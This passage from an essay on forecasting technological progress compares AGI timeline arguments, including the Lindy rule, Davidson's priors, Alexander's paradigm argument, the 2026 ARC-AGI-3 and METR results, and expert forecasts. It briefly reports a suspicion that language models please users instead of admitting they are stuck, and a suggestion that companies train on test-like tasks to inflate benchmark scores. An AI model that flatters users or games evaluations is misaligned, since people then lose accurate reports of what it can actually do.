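Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested how well such trends predict later costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They started with cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment, and kept the 53 that showed a clear improvement. For each past year, they used only the previous five years of data to estimate the average yearly fall in cost, extended that trend up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecast with actual costs.

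Their model is a random walk with drift. The logarithm of the cost falls by the same amount each year on average, and a random shock is added that later years do not undo. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

*K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of years of data. The *τ* term comes from future shocks, and the *τ*² term comes from error in the estimated trend, which grows with each year the forecaster extends the trend.

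In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with shocks of about 15%. The next table puts those values into the formula to illustrate the size of these errors. An error factor of 2 means that about two-thirds of actual costs would lie between half and twice the forecast.

| Years ahead | Expected fall in cost | Error factor, 5 years of data | Error factor, 30 years of data |
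|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1-fold | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6-fold | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 7.4-fold | 4.5 | 2.4 |

The real errors were somewhat larger than this formula implies, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond corrected for this and for differences in how erratic the technologies were, the errors for all 53 followed nearly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate roughly how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be, which nobody could do for a forecast of the chain reaction's date.

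This is good evidence that many technologies improve predictably, though leaving out 13 that had not clearly improved makes the pattern look more consistent. It is weaker evidence that many small ideas cause the improvement. If equal-sized ideas arrived at random and nothing else affected costs, the shocks would be smaller than the yearly trend whenever more than one idea arrived a year on average. For solar panels, the shocks were one and a half times as large as the trend, which would imply only one idea every two years or so. More likely, much of the variation came from other factors, such as the price of silicon, and it obscures any pattern in when ideas arrived.

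A forecast that extends a trend also partly assumes that someone will keep paying for the work that sustains it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, suggest that technological progress could slow down, citing *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. But Bloom and his colleagues also found that Moore's law had kept its pace for decades because the industry came to employ about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

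Forecasters also disagree about when a trend will end. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects each technology to level off in an S-shaped curve and a new one to take over, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so that overall progress stays exponential. The physicist Theodore Modis thinks the overall curve will level off too. The level at which a curve will flatten is hard to judge from its early part. Fisher and Severini note that in 2005 Modis expected internet use to settle at about 72% of people, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%. A weakness of Kurzweil's view is that it assumes somebody will find the next technology in time, when finding it may require the kind of insight whose timing cannot be predicted from a trend.

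### Problems that have resisted so far

For a single unsolved problem there may be no trend at all, only a record of failure. A simple way to use that record is the *Lindy rule*, which takes its name from a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long each other's careers would last. If people have tried for *a* years without success, the chance that they will have to wait more than *t* further years is

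*a*/(*a* + *t*)

The astrophysicist Richard Gott published the reasoning behind this formula in 1993. Someone who looks at a problem at a random moment during the time it remains unsolved is as likely to be in the first half of that time as in the second, so there is an even chance that at least as much time remains as has already passed. The same argument works for any fraction. The formula also follows from assuming a constant but unknown hazard rate and treating every value of it as equally likely at the start. Each year without a solution then makes high rates less plausible.

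For a 20-year-old problem, the Lindy rule gives an even chance of a solution within another 20 years, with a 90% range of about 1 to 380 years. With a known hazard rate, the range ended at 60 years. The Riemann hypothesis was about 166 years old at the start of 2026, so the rule gave it a 0.6% chance of being settled that year.

The main objection to the formula is that people can count from different starting dates. At the end of 1899, a century had passed since Cayley proposed fixed wings, which gives a 4% chance of powered flight within the next four years. Counting instead from Lilienthal's first glides, about eight years earlier, gives 33%. The Wrights flew four years later, but this does not show which date was the right one. People also tend to ask the question when something has just happened in the field, rather than at a random moment, and the formula takes no account of that.

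Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to improve on such rules in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He wanted to estimate when AI would be able to do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person and for no more money, which was his definition of general AI. He used only when research began, how much effort had gone into it since and how often people succeed at comparably ambitious goals, and deliberately ignored nearly all the evidence about how AI was progressing.

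The forecaster first chooses the chance of success in the very first year of trying, written here as 1/*N*. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success within the next *t* years is

*t*/(*N* + *n* − 1 + *t*)

With *N* = 1 this is the Lindy rule. A larger *N* has the same effect as assuming *N* − 1 years of failure before the work began, so the forecaster no longer has to believe that an ambitious goal was almost certain to be achieved immediately.

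Davidson counted years of failure from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth project, and his preferred value of *N* was 300. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 such years, so the chance of success was 1 in 364 for the next year and 16/379, or about 4%, by the end of 2036. The Lindy rule gives 20% for the same period.

The main objection to the method is that the answer depends heavily on *N*. With *N* = 100 the chance by 2036 is 9%, and with *N* = 1,000 it is 1.5%. Davidson chose his values by looking at groups such as famous mathematical conjectures and technologies that transformed people's work, but nobody can show that general AI belongs with one group rather than another. The formula also counts a year in which researchers nearly succeeded the same as one in which they learned nothing.

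Measuring effort in something other than years also makes a large difference. If the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, researchers will do as much work in the next seven years as in all the years before. The Lindy rule, applied to work instead of time, gives an even chance of success within seven years, however old the problem is. Davidson gave weight to measures like this, which is partly why his overall estimate for 2036 was about 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%.

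It can take decades to learn which forecast of a rare event is right. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, considers an event with a 2% chance of happening each year. Such an event takes 50 years on average to happen, and until it does, people who said 0% will have a better record than people who said 2%. The people who said 0% have a 67% chance of still being ahead after 20 years.

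Even the event itself may barely change the ranking. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. Over 50 years with one event, the squared errors add up to 0.98 for someone who always said 2%, and to 1 for someone who always said 0%. (A logarithmic score would punish the second forecaster without limit, which seems a better description of being certain and wrong.)

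Sempere also points out that updating on evidence works only if the forecaster has already thought of the true explanation. The physicists who assigned most of uranium's products to heavier elements had four years of evidence, but they had not considered fission as a possibility.

### Ideas that came before their time

Often people already have the idea for an invention and lack something else. In *Timing Technology*, Gwern rereads Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab and finds that the lab's researchers described much of ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s quite accurately. Few of them made fortunes from it, because they were usually some years too early or too late. Many people foresaw the smartphone, for example, but one industry watcher who expected it to take off in 2004 was repeatedly disappointed until sales suddenly soared.

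Virtual reality took longer to become practical. Gwern dates the idea to the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough. Jaron Lanier, who worked on early headsets, blames the delay on the cost of sensors, displays and batteries. Even the best-run virtual-reality project could not have solved this problem, because cheap displays and batteries came from much larger industries.

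Specialists are not always the best judges of when an idea has become practical. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, says that researchers had known about virtual reality's problems for decades but had little reason to publish a paper advising everyone to stop work for 20 years. Specialists can also misjudge what an idea still needs. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported fair agreement among his colleagues that hardware was not the chief obstacle to human-level AI. But the writer Gwern thinks the success of neural networks shows that the machines of the time were too weak by a factor of at least a million.

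However, a calculation that the time is wrong for an invention can be mistaken. Guglielmo Marconi set out to send radio signals across the Atlantic when physicists had good reason to think the waves would travel straight out into space. He succeeded because a layer of the upper atmosphere, which nobody had yet discovered, reflects them back.

Most of Gwern's examples are technologies that arrived, so we cannot use them to estimate how often foreseen technologies do. But they suggest a more hopeful kind of forecast, which is when an existing idea will become practical. If a device will become practical when a component costs a third as much, and that cost behaves like the cost of solar panels, the forecast date is about 11 years away. With 30 years of data, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives an error of roughly six years either way. That range is far too wide for an investor choosing when to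 start a company, but much narrower than 1 to 60 years.

Somebody must still notice that the conditions are in place. Luckey says that anyone could have built his headset in mid-2008 for about $500, but nobody was paying attention. He offered it to the public in 2012.

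## Whether general AI still needs a new idea, and what that does to its date

General AI, or AGI, would be an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Researchers disagree about whether companies can build it by enlarging and refining today's language models, or whether somebody first has to find a *new paradigm*, a way of building AI that differs from language models as much as language models differ from earlier AI. Nobody can say when a missing idea will turn up, so people who expect a new paradigm need a separate argument for concluding, as they often do, that general AI is a long way off.

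### The case that an idea is missing

The physicist David Deutsch gave an uncompromising version of this case in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He thought general AI must be possible, because a computer can in principle simulate anything that obeys the laws of physics, including a brain. But he thought the field had made no progress in six decades. He argued that machines lacked creativity, meaning the ability to guess at new explanations and criticise them, and that programmers could not even specify this ability without Karl Popper's theory of knowledge.

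Deutsch argued that general AI might be missing "just a single idea", because people have this creativity and other apes do not, although the genetic differences are small. He therefore did not infer that general AI was far away. In the recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin add that there is no sign that general AI is imminent and that progress in AI is not progress towards it. The second claim makes Deutsch's position hard to test, since nothing a language model achieves could count against it.

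Other sceptics propose specific new ideas. Yann LeCun proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that machines learn to predict how the world changes, in an abstract form instead of word by word. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

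Ilya Sutskever's doubts are more surprising, because he helped create AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist during its years of scaling. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview with Patel, he doubted that systems a hundred times larger would transform everything. His main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but has a less successful career than one who did well after 100 hours.

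Evolution may explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, since our ancestors needed to see and move well. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and evolution cannot have prepared them for those. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning, which machines could have too. He said he had ideas about it but could not discuss them. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue such ideas, so he has an interest in their being needed. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

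In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Tsvi expects that general AI still needs many new ideas. Evolution found the ideas behind the human mind through a vast search with a very informative test, and he thinks people have found few of them. His evidence is that language models do badly on truly new tasks, need far more data than a person, and do much less with what they know than a person with the same knowledge could. But he sets a high bar for AGI, defining it in an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, as something that affects the world on a very large scale in the way humanity has, by working out how to work things out.

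Some safety researchers think general AI might have to wait for a new idea and still arrive suddenly, taking everyone by surprise. They argue that the human brain is proof that a much more efficient method of learning exists. In their view, if somebody discovered it, one gaming graphics chip might be enough to train a human-level system, and the method could go from seeming irrelevant to surpassing people within two years. This is speculative, since no theory of the brain's cortex has yet produced a useful AI system.

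### The case for scaling and small improvements

Tsvi was debating Abram Demski, another safety researcher, who began by extrapolating from past models. GPT-2 wrote roughly like a middle-school pupil in 2019, and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject in 2023, so Demski argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Tsvi replied that it would not be odd, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Demski accepted that this defeated his first argument.

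Demski's second argument was better. A model that only predicts text can at best match what people write. Human feedback raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on checkable problems raises it further, because a computer can verify answers that no person supplied. OpenAI and its competitors had changed their methods twice in a few years when the old ones reached their limits, and Demski expected them to do so again.

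A listener compared this to whack-a-mole, because somebody can suggest a fix for each known weakness, but there will always be weaknesses nobody has thought of. Demski answered that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as they like and try again, and that they need to fix only the weaknesses that prevent AI from speeding up AI research.

On how much data the models need, he cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained language models to about GPT-2's level on roughly as much text as a person learns from. This is encouraging, but GPT-2 was not very good.

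Tsvi understood Demski to give about a 50% chance that general AI capable of rapidly improving itself would exist by 2029. Demski openly acknowledged that his estimates were unstable. He tended to expect superintelligence in decades after talking to Tsvi, and in less than ten years after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI systems overtake the best human programmers in early 2027 and then automate AI research. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Anthropic argues for extrapolation most directly in *When AI builds itself* (2026), saying that if the trend continues, AI could by 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks.

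Most researchers have been less confident. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mainly academics. Of those who answered its question about scaling up current approaches, 76% thought this was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Respondents were not asked for a date or told how much a method could change and still count as "current", so Demski could have agreed with the majority and kept his 50% estimate.

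Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about general AI depend less on technical facts than on people's views of how technology develops. The disagreement between Demski and Tsvi fits this quite well. They largely agreed about what the models of 2025 could not do, but disagreed about whether a run of successful fixes was a reason to expect more.

### Alexander's argument from the Lindy rule

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-authored *AI 2027*, accepts for the sake of argument the sceptics' premise that language models will never become general AI. He then asks how large the missing idea has to be.

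Alexander lists the main steps towards today's models as neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. He treats these steps as a family tree in which general AI will share some ancestor with language models, though it is unclear how far back. General AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. Alexander says LeCun and Marcus usually think the field took a wrong turn at the transformer.

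He then applies the Lindy rule, under which the best guide to how much longer a problem will last is how long it has lasted already. Nine years had passed since the transformer and sixteen since deep learning, so there is an even chance of another advance as large as the transformer within nine years, and of one as large as deep learning within sixteen. He puts the chance at 25% within three years for an advance the size of the transformer and within five for one the size of deep learning. Believers in language models expect general AI at about that time anyway.

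The arithmetic is correct. The rule gives a 25% chance that the wait will be less than a third of the time already passed, which is 3 years for an advance like the transformer (by 2029) and 5⅓ years for one like deep learning (by 2031). It also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be more than three times the time already passed, which means after 2053 for an advance like the transformer and after 2074 for one like deep learning.

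One objection is that good ideas are getting harder to find. Alexander replies that the number of AI researchers has grown very fast. He expects this to more than compensate, so he regards the Lindy estimate as an upper limit on the wait. If the Lindy rule applied to effort instead of time, and effort had grown by 20% a year since 2017 and kept growing at that rate, the 25% point would come after about 16 months.

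He also argues that laboratories have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and progress would resume where it left off. Extrapolating from language models could therefore give the right date even if language models are the wrong design.

The essay's estimate of "a few months" is its least convincing part. After Minsky and Papert showed the limits of the perceptron, 17 years passed before backpropagation became well known. Laboratories now have far more money and computing power than researchers did then, but much of that money depends on investors who expect scaling to continue. If scaling stalled, some investors might leave just when the laboratories needed to pay for the search for a new idea.

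### Which event starts the clock

The Lindy rule gives very different answers depending on which past advance the missing idea has to match. The table starts from 2026, and its last row is for anyone who agrees with Deutsch that there has been no real progress since Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines.

| The missing idea is as large as | Years since then | 25% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
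|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 71% |
| Human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 56% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 36% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 24% |
| The multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 8% |
| Everything since Turing, 1950 | 76 | 25 years | 6% |

The choice of row matters far more than the formula, and it is what the two sides disagree about. Alexander has a good reply to someone who says that AI needs another transformer, but much less of a reply to Deutsch.

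Estimates based on past advances depend heavily on the starting year. Alexander's list contains two advances of the required size, deep learning and the transformer. If we count two in the 16 years since 2010, the estimated chance of another within three years is 31%, but if we count two in the 59 years since 1967, it is 10%.

The dates also mix inventions with their first successful uses, which would give different timelines. The modern form of human feedback dates from 2017, not 2022, and researchers had backpropagation decades before 2010.

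### Whether one idea is enough

An advance as large as the transformer might still not lead to general AI. If each such advance has only an even chance of being the right one, the chance of having the right one within three years falls from 25% to 14%.

General AI may also need several ideas. On the Lindy rule's assumption of a constant but unknown rate, the chance of at least *k* advances within *t* years, when *a* years have passed since the last one, is

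(*t*/(*a* + *t*))^*k*

With *a* = 9, the chance of finding two transformer-sized ideas within three years is about 6%, and the chance of finding three is under 2%. The time needed for a 25% chance of finding them all is 3 years for one idea, 9 for two, 15 for three and 60 for ten.

Smaller ideas come faster. If the ten were each only as large as reasoning training, with two years on the clock, the 25% point would be about 13 years away. A forecaster who agrees with Tsvi that many ideas are missing therefore also has to say how large they are, because the number of ideas alone doesn't determine a date.

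### How soon a new idea would make a difference

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks most of that time went into building larger systems, which now exist, so a laboratory could quickly train a new design at full size. If he is wrong and the delay is again five years, the time by which general AI has a 25% chance of arriving moves from 3 years away to 8. With a delay of one year, it moves to 4.

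Sutskever's recollections support Alexander on computing power. He told Patel that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 graphics chips, roughly equal to two of today's. Researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but too little computing power to demonstrate them at a convincing scale. Sutskever thinks the field is now short of ideas instead, with more companies than ideas, because scaling "sucked out all the air in the room".

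Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more computing power. A company with 50 ideas would need a lot of computing power to tell which of them was the next transformer. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's lead over the LSTM widened, which supports his objection. A new design might also use existing chips inefficiently, as the LSTM does.

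But the idea may already be in print, as backpropagation was for years before it was widely used. If a 2019 paper contains the missing piece, Alexander's clock measures the wrong thing, because the wait is for somebody to notice the idea and try it on a large enough computer.

### What the results of 2026 favour

ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to what the sceptics say is missing. It puts an AI system into small, game-like environments without instructions, where it has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the environments.

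| Model | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At the release in March 2026 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard conditions | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's context features | September 2026 | 99.9% |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, explains the last two rows in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 62.7% comes from a standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and is the fair figure for comparing companies. The 99.9% comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model during a long task. Both scores date from the same day, so the difference is not progress over time. The foundation does not claim that Astra is general AI.

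A rise from under 1% to over 60% in six months is hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot cope with new situations. The second harness also illustrates Demski's point, since some engineering around the model removed nearly all the remaining failures. But OpenAI has not published how it trained Astra, so outsiders cannot tell whether a new idea was involved.

Sutskever gave Patel another explanation for results like these. Companies choose what to train on, and they want good scores at launch, so they may build practice tasks that resemble the tests. A model could then do very well on a test of learning without having become a much better learner. A test that nobody had prepared for would help show whether this happened with ARC-AGI-3.

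The research group METR measures an AI model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks, mainly in software, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. At the older doubling time of about seven months, the best model of March 2026 should have had a time horizon of about 7 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview that month was at least 16 hours.

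METR has since cut its figures for recent models by up to 20%, which doesn't change the trend much. A bigger problem is that METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The trend was faster than expected until the spring of 2026, but it can't be measured reliably after that. Also, a system that succeeds half the time is far from reliable enough for a company to leave it alone with a project for weeks.

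In 2025 Demski and Tsvi agreed that language models could not be trusted to prove new theorems. Demski suspected that the models had learned to please the user instead of admitting they were stuck, and that better training might fix this, while Tsvi took such failures as a sign of missing ideas. The mathematical results of 2026 clearly support Demski's view. Believers in a missing breakthrough had also compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, to show that money alone may not solve a hard problem, but that comparison has been much less convincing since November.

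Marcus's forecast has held up less well than Tsvi's. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) he expected progress to slow, and it did not. The AI Futures Project was broadly right that AI's programming skill would grow quickly, though its more dramatic predictions are for 2027 and later.

Some evidence supports the sceptics too. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run experiments but did not produce research the original authors would accept, which is the kind of weakness Tsvi describes. Sutskever said in 2025 that models seemed to have much less economic effect than their test scores implied. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that the share of firms seeing any effect of AI on their earnings had stayed at 37%. This is weaker evidence for a missing idea, because firms usually take years to reorganise around a new technology, however good it is.

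### Dates and definitions

Forecasts of general AI differ by decades, partly because people mean different things by it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date was 2116 when the question asked about every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so changing the wording moved the date by 69 years.

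The Forecasting Research Institute uses a demanding definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI, which only has to pass a few set tests, and another about a system that must also assemble a model car. The May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was about AI that builds its own successor. Sutskever said in his interview that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

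| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski, as Tsvi understood him | 2025 | Fast, unlimited self-improvement | About 50% by 2029 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
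| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | June 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two dates look earlier than they are because they are conditional on general AI arriving before 2100. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so a median of 2050 means only about a 40% chance by 2050. However, the institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

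Different definitions don't explain all of the spread. Clark expects AI to take over AI research within a few years, and such a system would presumably learn most office jobs soon afterwards. Anyone who accepts his dates would find it hard to accept 2050 for the institute's version.

### If AI systems look for the missing idea

Alexander and Demski both expect AI systems to help find whatever is missing. Language models would then only need to be good enough at AI research to discover what comes next, without becoming general AI themselves. Alexander gives a 25% chance of a transformer-sized idea within 3 years. Doubling the speed of research would shorten those 3 years to 18 months, and a tenfold increase would shorten them to about 4 months.

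These gains depend on AI speeding up every part of the work. If half the time goes into large training runs that cannot be sped up, making the other half ten times faster moves the 25% point only to about 20 months, and it could not fall below 18 months even if ideas came instantly.

The result also depends on how candidate ideas are tested, and no test for new AI designs is as quick and reliable as Lean is for proofs. AI systems should be best at finding the missing idea if it combines published methods and its value shows up early. If Deutsch is right that nobody has yet specified what to look for, they should do worst, because the search would have no test to use.

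Sceptics can therefore consistently say that a system unable to have new ideas will not find the one general AI needs. OpenAI is betting that they are wrong, and aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it reported that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks that take a few days while people still decide what to study. Such an intern can already shorten the search for improvements to language models. To shorten the wait for a new paradigm, it would also have to suggest directions its supervisors had not thought of, and no published measurement yet shows how often it does.
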